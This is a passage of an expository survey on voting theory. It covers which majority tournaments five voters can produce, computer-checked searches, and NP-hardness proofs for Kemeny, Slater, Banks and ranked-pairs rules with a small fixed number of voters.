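The contradiction comes from cyclic triangles. Every ranking reverses either one or two arcs of a cyclic triangle. At most two voters can reverse any given arc, so a triangle allows at most six reversals, and each of the five voters makes at least one. Therefore at most one voter can reverse two arcs of the same triangle. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan's program generated all the rankings within one arc of the maximum, about 1.66 billion of them, and searched for two that never both reverse two arcs of the same triangle.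 It found none, and every pair had at least 68 triangles in which both rankings reversed two arcs.

### From 600 million candidates to 43

Before that result, the smallest known tournament that five voters cannot produce had more than 600 million candidates. Bachmeier and colleagues found it using dominating sets. A dominating set is a group of candidates such that every candidate outside the group loses to at least one member. Alon and four colleagues showed in 2006 that a tournament produced by few voters has a small dominating set, however many candidates there are. For five voters, Fidler proved in 2011 that 12 candidates are always enough. But Graham and Spencer had shown in 1971 that no set of x candidates dominates a Paley tournament on more than x² · 2^(2x−2) candidates. For x = 12 this is 603,979,776, so five voters cannot produce any Paley tournament larger than that.

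Counting profiles and patterns had already shown that far smaller examples exist, with at most 41 candidates. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan reduced this bound to 38 by counting balanced patterns, again without identifying an example. They also raised the lower bound to 12. Three voters can produce 382,625,248 of the tournaments on eleven candidates, and for each of the other 521,128,000 a program found five rankings that produce it, with every contest decided by three votes to two.

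| Work | N(5) is at least | N(5) is at most | Smallest known example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachmeier and colleagues | 11 | 41 | over 600 million candidates |
| Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan | 12 | 38 | 43 candidates |
| *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* | 13 | 22 | 22 candidates |

### Giving the question to a solver

A satisfiability solver can determine whether k voters can produce a particular tournament. It takes true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, each of the form "at least one of these holds", and either finds values that meet all the conditions or proves that there are none.

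Bachmeier and colleagues use one variable for each voter and each ordered pair of candidates, which is true if the voter ranks the first candidate above the second. One set of conditions makes each voter's preferences a ranking, so a voter who ranks x above y and y above z must also rank x above z. Another set requires that, for each arc, some group of voters large enough for a majority agrees with it. Extra variables represent the possible groups, which keeps the number of conditions manageable. If the graph has ties, further conditions put exactly half of the voters on each side. If the solver finds values that meet all the conditions, those values give the ballots.

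For three voters, the solver took 12.5 seconds on average on random tournaments with 100 candidates. A program that tried every split of the arcs into the two groups of the three-voter condition already took about nine minutes with eight candidates. For five voters, the solver averaged 19 seconds on random tournaments with 23 candidates, but it ran for six weeks on the Paley tournament of the same size without reaching an answer.

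That tournament is difficult because it is so symmetric. It has 253 renamings of the candidates that leave every arc in place, and five voters can be listed in 120 orders, so the solver may reach the same dead end thousands of times with the candidates or voters relabeled. A random tournament lacks this symmetry and usually has many suitable profiles to find. Integer programming, the other standard tool, has a different problem. Its usual first step is to allow fractional votes, which never rules anything out because each voter can cast three fifths of a vote for every arc, giving each arc the three votes it needs.

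### Placing one candidate at a time

For *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan wrote a search program for this problem. It starts with five candidates and lists every way five voters can rank them with the correct majorities. For the sets of five that they used in Paley tournaments, there are 8,031 ways if the order of the voters doesn't matter. The program then inserts the other candidates into the five rankings one at a time. At each step it chooses the candidate with the fewest possible positions left, and it backtracks as soon as some candidate has none.

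Symmetry shortens the list of starting points. Any arc of a Paley tournament can be mapped to any other by a symmetry of the tournament, so if a suitable profile exists, there is one in which some voter's top two candidates are one of two chosen ordered pairs. In one pair the first candidate beats the second, and in the other the second beats the first. For 23 candidates this leaves 2,591 starting points. None of them led to a complete profile, so N(5) is at most 23. The search took 34 core-hours on a laptop.

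The 23-candidate Paley tournament is one of 37 doubly regular tournaments of that size, in which each candidate beats eleven others and any two candidates beat exactly five of the same opponents. Five voters cannot produce any of the 37. Removing one candidate from some of them gives eight different 22-candidate tournaments that five voters also cannot produce, and reversing one arc in one of the eight gives a ninth. The most symmetric of these 22-candidate tournaments consists of two copies of the 11-candidate Paley tournament with a regular pattern of arcs between them.

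If any one candidate is removed from any of these nine examples, five voters can produce the remaining pattern. They can also produce the 23-candidate Paley tournament if any one of its arcs is reversed. Balance seems to matter more than symmetry, since 32 of the 37 doubly regular tournaments have no symmetry.

Predictability alone does not determine whether five voters can produce a tournament. The Paley tournaments on 11 and 23 candidates both have a predictability of 7/11, but five voters can produce only the smaller one.

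| Candidates | Arcs | Most arcs that one ranking agrees with | Predictability | Majority dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21 | 14 | 0.667 | 3 |
| 11 | 55 | 35 | 0.636 | 5 |
| 19 | 171 | 107 | 0.626 | 5 |
| 23 | 253 | 161 | 0.636 | 7 or more |
| 31 | 465 | 285 | 0.613 | 7 or more |
| 43 | 903 | 543 | 0.601 | 7 or more |
| 47 | 1,081 | 658 | 0.609 | 5 or more |

Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan conjecture that five voters cannot produce any Paley tournament on 23 or more candidates. Only finitely many cases are in doubt, because the predictability of these tournaments tends to 1/2 and so eventually stays below 3/5.

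### Checking that nothing was missed

Anyone can check a profile by counting its votes, but a search that finds no profile can't be checked this way. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan therefore had a satisfiability solver prove four of their negative results again and log every step, and a separate program checked the logs. Their encoding has a variable for each pair of voter and arc, which is true if the voter disagrees with the arc. For each arc, at least one voter in every group of three must agree with it. For each voter and each set of three candidates, two conditions rule out circular preferences. With five voters and 22 candidates, the encoding has 1,155 variables and 17,710 conditions.

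The solver could not handle such a problem whole, so the proof divides it into cases according to how the voters rank a few candidates. For the 23-candidate Paley tournament, ranking six candidates gives 3,414,729 cases. Symmetry reduces these to 343,896, and the solver refuted each one. Another logged proof shows that the list of cases is complete. The symmetry argument is a short proof on paper that people still have to check. Two of the four certified results concern 22-candidate tournaments, so the bound N(5) ≤ 22 does not depend on trusting the original search program.

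The lower bound of 13 needed a different shortcut, because there are about 154 billion tournaments on twelve candidates. Each consists of an eleven-candidate tournament and one more candidate, who can have any of 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations of wins and losses. For each eleven-candidate tournament, a program generated five-voter profiles and recorded which combinations were possible when a twelfth candidate was inserted into the five rankings. This settled all 2,048 cases for 99.5 per cent of the eleven-candidate tournaments, and individual searches settled the rest. Five voters were enough for every twelve-candidate tournament, even with every majority three to two.

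It is an open question whether N(5) is exactly 22. The searches on 21 candidates found no tournament that needs more than five voters, but they covered only a few thousand tournaments, most of them close relatives of the doubly regular ones, out of roughly 3 × 10⁴³.

### Recognising k-inducible graphs is NP-complete

These computations decide particular cases. When Bachmeier and colleagues wrote, it was open for each fixed k ≥ 3 whether a fast algorithm could decide if k voters can produce a given pattern. Brandt and Frank proved in November 2026 that this problem is NP-complete for every such k. It is in NP because a list of k ballots that produces the pattern can be checked quickly, and it is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm exists only if P = NP.

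For three voters, Brandt and Frank's reduction starts from a puzzle about variables that can each take the value 1 or 2. The puzzle lists sets of three variables, called clauses, and asks for values such that no clause has the same value three times. They turn the puzzle into a tournament that three voters can produce exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Voters 1 and 2 represent the two values, and voter 3's ranking is almost completely fixed.

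Fixing voter 3's ranking is the hard part, because the majorities alone don't determine which voter is which. But exactly one voter dissents from each arc of a cyclic triangle, so such an arc can identify a voter. Brandt and Frank found an eight-candidate tournament in which whoever dissents from one particular arc must agree with a second one, whichever way the second one points. Six of the eight candidates stay fixed in the tournament being built. The ends of the second arc can then be any candidate from the puzzle and any of a row of extra candidates called separators. The identified voter must therefore agree with every arc between the puzzle's candidates and the separators, which forces this voter to rank the puzzle's candidates in blocks, in a prescribed order.

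The construction relies on how voter 3's ranking constrains the other two voters. If voter 3 disagrees with an arc, voters 1 and 2 must both agree with it. Otherwise, at least one of them must.

1. Each appearance of a variable in a clause gets its own candidate, and all these candidates beat a candidate z, whom voter 3 ranks last. Voter 3 therefore agrees with these arcs, and each needs the support of voter 1 or voter 2 as well.
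2. The arcs among the candidates for the same variable run against voter 3's ranking, so voters 1 and 2 must both rank these candidates in the same order. Whichever of them ranks the last of these candidates above z then ranks all of them above z. That voter's number is the variable's value.
3. Each clause also has four ordinary candidates, who lose to z. Voter 3 dissents from these arcs too, so voters 1 and 2 both rank z above the four.
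4. If the three variables in a clause had the same value, one voter would rank all three of their candidates above z, and therefore above the four ordinary ones. The arcs among these seven candidates make that impossible, but they allow every other combination of values.

A puzzle with m clauses becomes a tournament on 10m + 7 candidates, so the translation is fast, and computing the majority dimension of a tournament is therefore NP-hard. It also means that, unless P = NP, no finite list of forbidden smaller patterns can describe what three voters can produce, because one could check such a list quickly. The list that starts with the 20-arc arrangement on eight candidates and the 40 further arrangements on nine is therefore almost certainly infinite.

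For more than three voters, Brandt and Frank add voters who rank the original candidates in one fixed order or its reverse. These extra voters cancel out if k is odd. If k is even, one is left over, and the construction turns some arcs into ties to allow for it. Forcing the extra voters into these rankings takes large grids of additional candidates. The size of the grids, which Brandt and Frank describe as astronomically large, depends only on k, so the translation still counts as fast. They report that AI models found the proofs. ChatGPT Astra 6.2 found the reduction for three voters and Claude Fable 5.2 extended it to more voters, and Brandt and Frank then simplified the construction.

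## How does a hardness proof turn a graph into an election?

Brandt and Frank's theorem is about how hard it is to find ballots that produce a given graph when the number of voters is fixed. Most hardness proofs about voting rules don't fix the number of voters, so the ballots are easy to find and the difficulty lies in determining the winner. The standard example is a rule that John Kemeny proposed in 1959.

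### Kemeny's rule as a problem about graphs

Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking of all the candidates with the lowest Kemeny score, or all such rankings if several tie. A ranking's score is the number of pairs of candidates that it and a ballot put in different orders, added up over all the ballots. On Condorcet's ballots abc, bca and cab, the ranking abc disagrees with each of the other two ballots about two pairs, so its score is 4. The rankings bca and cab also score 4, and the other three rankings score 5.

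The score depends on the ballots only through the margins, apart from a constant. Suppose x beats y by p votes to q. A ranking with x above y disagrees with q voters about this pair. A ranking with y above x disagrees with p voters, and p = q + (p − q), which is the minority's votes plus the margin. A tied pair costs the same either way. Adding up all the pairs gives

Kemeny score = minority votes in all contests + margins of the majorities that the ranking contradicts.

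In a tied contest, either side counts as the minority. The first term is the same for every ranking, so Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the smallest total margin. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) proves the identity in this form.

A feedback arc set is a set of arcs whose reversal leaves a graph without cycles, and the feedback arc set problem is to find the smallest one. If we write the candidates from left to right in the order of some ranking, the arcs that the ranking contradicts point left. Reversing them makes every arc point right, so they form a feedback arc set. Conversely, if reversing some arcs removes every cycle, the new graph fits a ranking that contradicts exactly the reversed arcs. The size of the smallest feedback arc set is therefore the smallest number of arcs that a ranking can contradict. When the arcs have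 weights, the problem is to minimize the total weight of the set, and Kemeny's rule solves this on the weighted majority graph.

Translating elections into graphs shows that a fast algorithm for feedback arc sets would also compute Kemeny rankings. It doesn't show that Kemeny rankings are hard to compute, because the graphs that come from votes might be a special, easy kind. A hardness proof has to translate arbitrary graphs into elections, which McGarvey's theorem makes possible.

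### One couple for each arc

Richard Karp's 1972 list of NP-hard problems included the feedback arc set problem. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick used it in *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won* (1989) to prove that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard to compute. The reduction, which Peters also describes, starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph with n points and E arcs has a feedback arc set of at most t arcs.

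1. Make each point a candidate.
2. For each arc, add McGarvey's couple, so that every arc has a margin of 2 and all other pairs tie.
3. Ask whether some ranking has a Kemeny score of at most E · (n(n − 1)/2 − 1) + 2t.
4. Give the same answer to the question about the graph.

We can work out the threshold one couple at a time. The two voters in a couple disagree about n(n − 1)/2 − 1 pairs, and on each of these pairs any ranking contradicts exactly one of the two voters. On the remaining pair, the ranking agrees with both voters if it respects the arc and contradicts both if it does not. So each couple adds n(n − 1)/2 − 1 points to the ranking's score, plus 2 if the ranking contradicts the couple's arc.

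Suppose the graph has arcs a→b, b→c, c→a, c→d and d→b. Its two cycles, a→b→c→a and b→c→d→b, share only the arc b→c. The election has two voters for each arc, so ten in total. The table compares their ballots with the ranking cdab, which disagrees with the graph only on b→c.

| Arc | Ballots | Disagreements with cdab | Couple's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a→b | abcd, dcab | 4 + 1 | 5 |
| b→c | bcad, dabc | 4 + 3 | 7 |
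| c→a | cabd, dbca | 2 + 3 | 5 |
| c→d | cdab, bacd | 0 + 5 | 5 |
| d→b | dbac, cadb | 4 + 1 | 5 |

The Kemeny score of cdab is 27, and the margin form gives the same number. Each of the five arcs is a six-to-four win, so these contests contribute 5 × 4 = 20 minority votes, and the tie between a and d adds 5. The ranking contradicts one majority, b→c, whose margin of 2 brings the total to 27. For t = 1 the threshold is 27, so the answer is yes. For t = 0 it is 25, which no ranking reaches because the graph has a cycle. The only other best ranking is cadb, because reversing b→c is the only way to break both cycles with one reversal, and a ranking that contradicts only b→c must put c first and b last.

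Bartholdi and colleagues list Stearns's 1959 paper in their references but not McGarvey's. Stearns's ballots would also work here, because they give every arc a margin of 2, and they would require only six voters for this graph. The constant would drop from 25 to 13 and the best score from 27 to 15, but the best rankings would be the same.

The score of a given ranking is easy to compute, so a fast algorithm for finding a best ranking would also answer the threshold question. Finding a best ranking is therefore NP-hard too. Deciding whether a given candidate comes first in some best ranking seems to be even harder. As Madarasi recounts, Hemaspaandra, Spakowski and Vogel showed that this problem is complete for a class called Θ₂ᵖ, which contains the problems that a fast algorithm could solve if it could submit one batch of NP questions and get all the answers at once. In the graph, a candidate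 comes first in some best ranking exactly when some smallest feedback arc set contains every arc that points to the candidate, so couples can turn this graph question into an election question too.

Even checking whether a given ranking is a best one is hard. A ranking with a lower score proves that it is not, but if it is a best one, there is probably no short proof of that in general. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra showed that this problem is complete for coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a quickly checkable proof.

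Bartholdi and colleagues drew a broader conclusion, which they called an impracticality theorem. Any rule for choosing rankings is NP-hard to compute if it treats the candidates alike, satisfies a version of Condorcet's principle of following pairwise majorities, and is consistent. Consistency means that if two groups of voters choose the same ranking separately, they also choose it when they vote together. The theorem follows from the NP-hardness of Kemeny's rule, which Young and Levenglick had proved in 1978 to be the only rule with all three properties.

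### Conditions on the translation

A reduction has to write out its ballots quickly. The reduction in the 1989 proof can do so because McGarvey's construction uses at most n(n − 1) ballots for a graph with n points. For a hundred points, the ballots contain at most 990,000 names.

Large margins can break this condition. A reduction might need one majority to outweigh all the others combined, and the obvious way to do this is to use margins of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The fiftieth of these margins alone requires more than 10¹⁵ voters. If every voter's ballot is listed separately, the margins must therefore be no larger than some fixed power of the length of the original input.

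The alternative is to list each distinct ranking once, with the number of voters who cast it. This allows exponentially large margins, because an entry such as "2⁴⁹ voters: abcd" is short. But an algorithm that takes one step per ballot is fast when every ballot is written out and slow when the input contains only the counts, so hardness for lists with counts doesn't imply hardness for lists of individual ballots. The distinction doesn't matter for Kemeny's rule, because margins of 2 are enough.

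The translation also has to start from a problem that is hard on graphs that votes can produce. Karp's graphs may contain both a→b and b→a, but two candidates cannot beat each other. Charbit, Thomassé and Yeo (2007), in *The Minimum Feedback Arc Set Problem is NP-hard for Tournaments*, point out that one can delete such a pair of arcs. Every ranking contradicts one of the two, so deleting them lowers the answer by exactly one. No ranking can agree with an arc from a point to itself, so deleting it also lowers the answer by one. McGarvey's theorem covers the remaining graph.

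### Elections with an odd number of voters

The construction adds voters in pairs, so the number of voters is always even. With an odd number of voters, the majority graph is always a tournament, so the reduction can't start from an arbitrary graph with missing arcs. The 1989 reduction therefore doesn't by itself rule out a fast method for elections with an odd number of voters.

A simple way round this for Kemeny's rule is to cast L copies of each couple, where 2L is more than n(n − 1)/2, and add one voter with any ranking. Each contradicted arc of the graph then adds 2L points to a ranking's score, while the extra voter adds at most n(n − 1)/2, so the score still determines the number of contradicted arcs. For the graph above, L = 4 gives 41 voters. If the extra voter casts abcd, the best score is 4 × 27 + 3 = 111, which is 11 more than the constant 4 × 25. Since 11 lies between 8 and 16,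 the best ranking contradicts one arc.

This doesn't work for Slater's rule, which ignores the size of the majorities and chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest arcs. When ties are possible, Slater's rule is the feedback arc set problem, and McGarvey's ballots carry its hardness over directly. But with an odd number of voters, the last voter breaks every tie the others leave, and each arc this creates counts as much as an original one. A graph with few arcs has far more tied pairs than arcs, so the new arcs can outweigh the original ones.

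Jørgen Bang-Jensen and Carsten Thomassen conjectured in 1992 that the feedback arc set problem is NP-hard even on tournaments. Ailon, Charikar and Newman came close to proving this in 2005 with a randomized reduction, and three proofs without randomness had appeared by 2007.

Alon's *Ranking tournaments* enlarges the original graph so that its arcs outweigh the unwanted ones. The proof starts from a graph on n points with at most three arcs entering and three leaving each point, since the problem is still NP-hard on such graphs. It replaces each point with n⁴ copies and each arc with all n⁸ arcs between the corresponding copies. At least one best ranking keeps the copies of each point together, so the smallest feedback arc set becomes exactly n⁸ times as large.

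Next he takes the missing arcs from the Paley tournament on p candidates, for a prime p between n⁵ and 2n⁵. These arcs are spread so evenly that every ranking agrees with almost exactly half of them. For any ranking, the numbers of arcs that agree and disagree with it differ by at most a constant times p^{3/2} log p, which is roughly n^{7.5} log n. For large n this is less than n⁸, the amount that contradicting a single arc of the original graph adds to the count of contradicted arcs. The minimum number of arcs that a ranking of the tournament can contradict therefore determines the answer for the original graph.

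Charbit and colleagues independently found a similar proof that uses a different evenly spread pattern in the gaps. They note that Alon submitted his paper six months before theirs.

Conitzer (2005) gives a more direct proof in *Computing Slater Rankings Using Similarities Among Candidates*. It starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some choice of truth values satisfies at least t clauses in a list, where a clause is a statement such as "p is true or q is false". Each variable gets six groups of M candidates. Three of them, here called T, F and N, form a cycle in which everyone in N beats everyone in T, T beats F, and F beats N. All three beat the other groups, L₁, L₂ and L₃. L₁ beats L₂ and L₃, and L₂ beats L₃. The groups of earlier variables beat those of later ones.

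Some best ranking keeps every group together, because the members of a group have the same results against everyone outside it. Suppose other candidates separate two parts of a group. If at least half of them beat the group, the upper part can move down past them to join the lower part without contradicting more arcs. If at least half lose to the group, the lower part can move up in the same way.

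Any ranking must break the cycle among T, F and N, and the orders TFN, FNT and NTF are equally good. A variable counts as true if T comes first and false if F comes first. The construction still needs to make rankings score better when they satisfy clauses.

Each clause has one candidate. If the clause contains "p is true", its candidate beats p's groups N, F and L₁ and loses to T, L₂ and L₃. If it contains "p is false", T and F swap roles. Against the groups of a variable that the clause doesn't mention, the candidate beats T, F and N and loses to the others. It therefore beats three of each variable's groups and loses to the other three, so placing it above or below all six contradicts 3M arcs. The only better position is immediately below the T group of a variable that the clause needs to be true, or the F group of one it needs to be false, if that group comes first among the variable's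 six. There the candidate contradicts only its defeats by L₂ and L₃, which is 2M arcs. A candidate can be in only one place, so each satisfied clause reduces the number of contradicted arcs by M, however many of its parts are true.

The proof uses the number of candidates in a group as a weight. An arc between two groups of M candidates represents M² contests, so breaking up the order of the groups never helps. The directions of the arcs between clause candidates don't matter, because there are fewer than M such arcs. With K clauses and V variables, any M greater than 6KV + K² is large enough. M therefore stays within the polynomial limit, but even ten variables and twenty clauses give about 96,000 candidates. For that many candidates, McGarvey's construction would use about 9.2 billion ballots and Stearns's about 96,000.

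This result applies to Kemeny's rule on ballots where every majority has the same size, because Kemeny's rule and Slater's rule then choose the same rankings. Debord's construction provides such ballots, with every margin equal to 1.

### What McGarvey's theorem contributes

In all these proofs, the hardness comes from Karp's theorem and the results of Alon and Conitzer, which are about graphs. McGarvey's and Debord's theorems transfer these results to elections. Without that transfer, the hard graphs might never arise from votes. But the transfer alone doesn't make a voting rule hard to compute. Copeland's rule, for example, has to handle exactly the same majority graphs as Slater's, yet it is easy to compute because it only counts each candidate's wins and losses.

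The reduction doesn't preserve approximation ratios, because the Kemeny score includes a constant. In the example, a ranking that contradicts three arcs gives a feedback arc set three times as large as the smallest one, but its Kemeny score is 31, compared with the best score of 27. So a proof that the smallest feedback arc set is hard to approximate doesn't automatically show that the best Kemeny score is hard to approximate. In fact, it is easy to get within a factor of two. The number of disagreements between two rankings satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between two ballots is at most the sum of their distances from the best ranking. Averaging over all pairs of voters shows that a ballot picked at random has, on average, at most twice the best score, so at least one ballot is within that bound.

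### The Banks set

The same method works for rules unrelated to feedback arc sets, as long as one can encode a hard problem in a majority graph. A group of candidates is a chain if their majorities form a ranking, and the Banks rule elects the top candidate of every chain that no other candidate can join. Bachmeier and colleagues describe a reduction by Brandt and others from 3SAT. This is the NP-complete problem of whether some choice of truth values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause offers three alternatives such as "p is true" or "q is false".

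The clauses form a row, and each clause has three candidates, one for each alternative. One extra candidate goes between each clause and the next. Each clause's three candidates form a stage, and each extra candidate is a stage of its own. Candidates in earlier stages beat those in later ones, except that if one stands for "p is true" and the other for "p is false", the later one beats the earlier. There is also a candidate c₀ and a guard for each stage. Candidate c₀ beats everyone in the row and loses to every guard. Each guard loses to the candidates in its own stage and beats everyone else in the row. Later guards beat earlier ones.

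Suppose that c₀ is at the top of a chain that nobody can join. No guard is in the chain, because every guard beats c₀. If the chain had no candidate from some stage, that stage's guard would beat everyone in it and could join at the top. So the chain contains a candidate from every stage, and hence at least one alternative from every clause. It can't contain contradictory alternatives, because if it contained "p is true" from one clause and "p is false" from a later one, the extra candidate just after the earlier clause would complete a cycle: "p is true" beats the extra candidate, who beats "p is false", who beats "p is true". The alternatives in the chain therefore give a consistent choice of truth values that satisfies every clause.

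Conversely, if such a choice exists, c₀ forms a chain with all the extra candidates and one true alternative from each clause. No guard can join it, because each guard beats c₀ but loses to a candidate from its own stage. Other candidates from the row may be able to join, but c₀ stays on top. So c₀ wins under the Banks rule exactly when all the clauses can be true together.

A list of r clauses gives 6r − 1 candidates. The graph has no ties, so McGarvey's ballots produce it, and dropping any one ballot leaves an odd number of voters and the same majorities. The Banks rule depends only on the arcs, so the proof needs no threshold and no control over the margins.

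## Does the hardness survive with a fixed small number of voters?

The reductions so far produce elections in which the number of voters grows with the number of candidates. In the proof about the Banks set, a list of 100 clauses becomes a graph on 599 candidates, and Stearns's method needs about 600 voters to produce it. A metasearch engine merges the result lists of several search engines, so it has a handful of voters and thousands of candidates. The reductions don't show that merging five lists is hard. With a fixed number of voters, most graphs on many candidates can't be produced, and the hard ones might all be among those.

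A hardness proof for k voters must therefore show that k voters can produce every graph the reduction builds. Hardness for k voters implies hardness for k + 2, because adding a ballot and its reverse changes no margin. It is therefore enough to find the smallest odd number and the smallest even number of voters for which the problem is hard.

Kemeny's rule chooses a ranking that contradicts the smallest total margin, and finding one is easy with one or two voters. With one voter, the ballot itself is the best ranking. With two, any contest they disagree on is a tie and adds nothing to the total, so a ranking is best exactly when it matches the voters on every contest where they agree. Either voter's ballot does this.

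### Four voters

Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues proved in 2001 that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard with four voters. Their proof contained a small error, which Biedl, Brandenburg and Deng corrected in 2009. Bachmeier and colleagues give a short version of the argument. It starts from the feedback arc set problem, which is to find the fewest arcs one can reverse to remove every cycle from a graph. The argument then replaces each arc a→b with a→x→b, where x is a new candidate used only for that arc.

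Splitting each arc in two doesn't change the minimum number of arcs that must be removed to break every cycle. Each cycle in the original graph corresponds to a cycle of twice the length in the split graph. If a set of arcs breaks every cycle in the original, then taking either half of each arc in the set breaks every cycle in the split graph. Conversely, if a set of halves breaks every cycle in the split graph, the arcs they came from break every cycle in the original.

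Two pairs of voters can produce the whole split graph, however many candidates there are. Each new candidate has only two arcs, because it loses to one original candidate and beats another. The first halves of the split arcs therefore form stars centred on original candidates, and no two of these stars share a candidate. The second halves form another set of separate stars in the same way. One pair of voters can produce any number of separate stars, so each pair produces one of the two sets.

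We take the graph with arcs a→b, b→c, c→a, c→d and d→b, and split these arcs with the vertices v, w, x, y and z, in that order.

| Couple | Ballots | Arcs |
|---|---|---|
| First halves | avbwcxydz, dzcyxbwav | a→v, b→w, c→x, c→y, d→z |
| Second halves | xavzbwcyd, ydwczvbxa | v→b, w→c, x→a, y→d, z→b |

McGarvey's construction for the original graph used ten voters and four candidates, while this election has four voters and nine candidates. Ten of its 36 contests are 3–1 wins and the other 26 are ties. The ranking cxyavdzbw contradicts only one win, w→c, so its Kemeny score is 26 × 2 + 10 × 1 + 2 = 64. This is the minimum because the graph has a cycle, so every ranking must contradict at least one win.

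Another best ranking contradicts b→w instead and puts the new candidate w first. This doesn't affect the score, but it matters for questions about who wins. Madarasi adds one more candidate per arc, so only original candidates can come first in a best ranking.

The argument doesn't work for an odd number of voters, because the last voter would break every tie and so add many unwanted arcs.

### Seven voters

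With an odd number of voters, the graphs in the hardness proof must be tournaments. Bachmeier and colleagues therefore started from the tournaments Conitzer had used to prove that Slater's rule is NP-hard, and showed how to produce a slightly altered version of them with seven voters.

Their method begins with a single voter whose ranking gets most of the arcs right. Pairs of voters then correct the rest, as in Fiol's method, since two voters who both oppose a one-vote result reverse it. The number of pairs depends on how the wrong arcs divide into graphs that two voters can produce.

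Conitzer's tournament has one candidate for each clause and six groups of candidates for each variable. The groups N, T and F form the cycle N→T→F→N, and all three beat the groups L₁, L₂ and L₃. The first voter ranks the variables in order, lists the groups of each as N T F L₁ L₂ L₃, and puts the clause candidates last. This ranking disagrees with the tournament on F against N and on every contest that a clause candidate wins.

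The first couple ranks every clause candidate above all the N, T and F groups, which gives a single bilevel graph. This is correct whenever the clause doesn't mention the variable. If a clause contains "p is true", we still need p's group T to beat the clause candidate and the clause candidate to beat L₁. If it contains "p is false", we need p's group F to beat the clause candidate and the clause candidate to beat L₂. Conitzer used L₁ in both cases. Changing it to L₂ in the second case keeps the corrections for the two kinds of statement separate, and his proof still works.

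Two more couples are enough for these corrections if no variable appears too often. To ensure this, the authors give each appearance of a variable its own copy and add the two-part clauses "copy 1 is false or copy 2 is true", "copy 2 is false or copy 3 is true", and so on round to copy 1. These clauses force all the copies to have the same value. Each copy then appears in only one of the original three-part clauses, and each of the statements "this copy is true" and "this copy is false" appears in only one two-part clause.

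One pair of voters makes the T and F groups beat the candidates of two-part clauses, makes the candidates of three-part clauses beat the L groups, and reverses the contest between F and N. The last pair swaps the roles of the two-part and three-part clauses. This gives seven voters in total, and every margin is 1, so Kemeny's rule and Slater's rule choose the same rankings and are both NP-hard. Before this result, nobody had proved Kemeny's rule hard for any fixed odd number of voters.

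### Other rules with few voters

The same approach works for other rules, and Bachmeier and colleagues found that none of the proofs they examined needs more than 11 voters.

| Number of voters | Rules that are NP-hard from this number on |
|---|---|
| 5 | Banks |
| 7 | Kemeny, Slater, tournament equilibrium set |
| 8 | Ranked pairs (with 9 unsettled) |

Two of these rules, the Banks set and the tournament equilibrium set, require a tournament, so only odd numbers of voters are relevant for them. The entry for Kemeny's rule leaves out the earlier result for four and six voters.

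In the reduction for the Banks set, one voter ranks the guards from last to first, then c₀, then the stages in order. Two kinds of arc run against this ranking. First, the candidates in each stage should beat their own guard. These arcs form separate stars, so one couple can produce them. Second, when "p is true" and "p is false" appear in different clauses, the later candidate should beat the earlier one. If the two statements alternate, some candidates beat an earlier opponent and lose to a later one, and no single couple can produce that. The reduction therefore replaces each clause with six clauses that use four new variables, and orders the new list so that, for every variable p, all the clauses with "p is true" come before those with "p is false". Every "p is false" candidate then beats every "p is true" candidate. These arcs form a bilevel graph, and one couple produces them for all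 the variables.

The tournament equilibrium set is defined recursively. A group X of candidates is retentive if, for every x in X, applying the rule to the candidates who beat x selects only members of X. The winners are the members of the minimal retentive groups. The tournaments in its hardness proof resemble those for the Banks set but need one more pair of voters.

Ranked pairs depends on the size of the margins. It goes through the contests from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each result unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. Contests with equal margins can be taken in any order, and a candidate wins if some order puts that candidate on top. The reduction needs margins of 2 and 4. Four pairs of voters produce these margins, with each pair producing the arcs of a set of disjoint stars. Two of the pairs both produce the arcs that need margin 4. Each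 clause candidate has at most three incoming arcs from the variables, each produced by a different pair.

For an odd number of voters, the construction raises the margins to 3 and 5 and gives every tied pair a margin of 1. Ranked pairs considers these new arcs last, when they can no longer affect the winner in question. This version uses 11 voters, so these results leave the case of nine voters open.

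A small number of voters can also produce most of the majority graphs in collected data. Of the 60 tournaments with cycles found in PrefLib, three voters can produce 58. Five voters can produce another, which has 240 candidates, and the solver did not finish on the last, which has 242. A rule that is hard to compute only for graphs that need many voters would rarely be hard on such data, so it matters that these hardness proofs work with so few.

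### Deciding who wins

Under Kemeny's rule, deciding whether a given candidate comes first in some best ranking is Θ₂ᵖ-complete. Lampis (2021), in *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP*, confirmed a conjecture by proving the same for Slater's rule. The Slater problem was previously known only to be NP-hard and in Θ₂ᵖ.

The proof starts from a list of clauses that are all satisfied when every variable is false. The question is whether a particular variable is true in some satisfying assignment with the most true variables. Lampis adapts Conitzer's tournament by adding two candidates to one group in each variable's cycle, so that the order for "true" contradicts slightly fewer arcs than the order for "false". The best rankings then correspond to satisfying assignments with the most true variables. The particular variable gets three extra candidates instead of two,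 which breaks ties in favour of making it true but never outweighs making two other variables true. A chosen candidate then comes first in some best ranking exactly when the answer is yes.

The small differences only work if the groups are enormous. Lampis sets the size of the large groups at the 25th power of the total number of variables and clauses, so ten variables and twenty clauses would give groups of about 10³⁷ candidates. The translation still takes polynomial time.

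Seven voters can also produce these tournaments, divided in much the same way into one single voter and three pairs of voters. Every majority is again four to three, so the hardness result also holds for Kemeny's rule.

### Three voters

Dwork and colleagues asked in 2001 whether Kemeny's rule is hard for three voters, and the question remained open for 25 years. Peters points out that the seven-voter proof cannot simply be reduced to three voters, because three voters cannot produce Conitzer's tournament even for the four clauses "x or y or z", "not x or y", "not y or z" and "not z or x". In July 2026 he published a proof of hardness for three voters that uses a new tournament designed to come from three ballots.

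The proof starts from the maximum cut problem, where the task is to divide a network's points into a left side and a right side so that as many links as possible run between the sides. Deciding whether some division has at least k such links is NP-complete.

**One point of the network.** Each point becomes six groups of candidates, A to F, and every group has the same very large number M of members. Earlier letters beat later ones, with three exceptions: D beats A, E beats B and F beats C. Three ballots produce this pattern:

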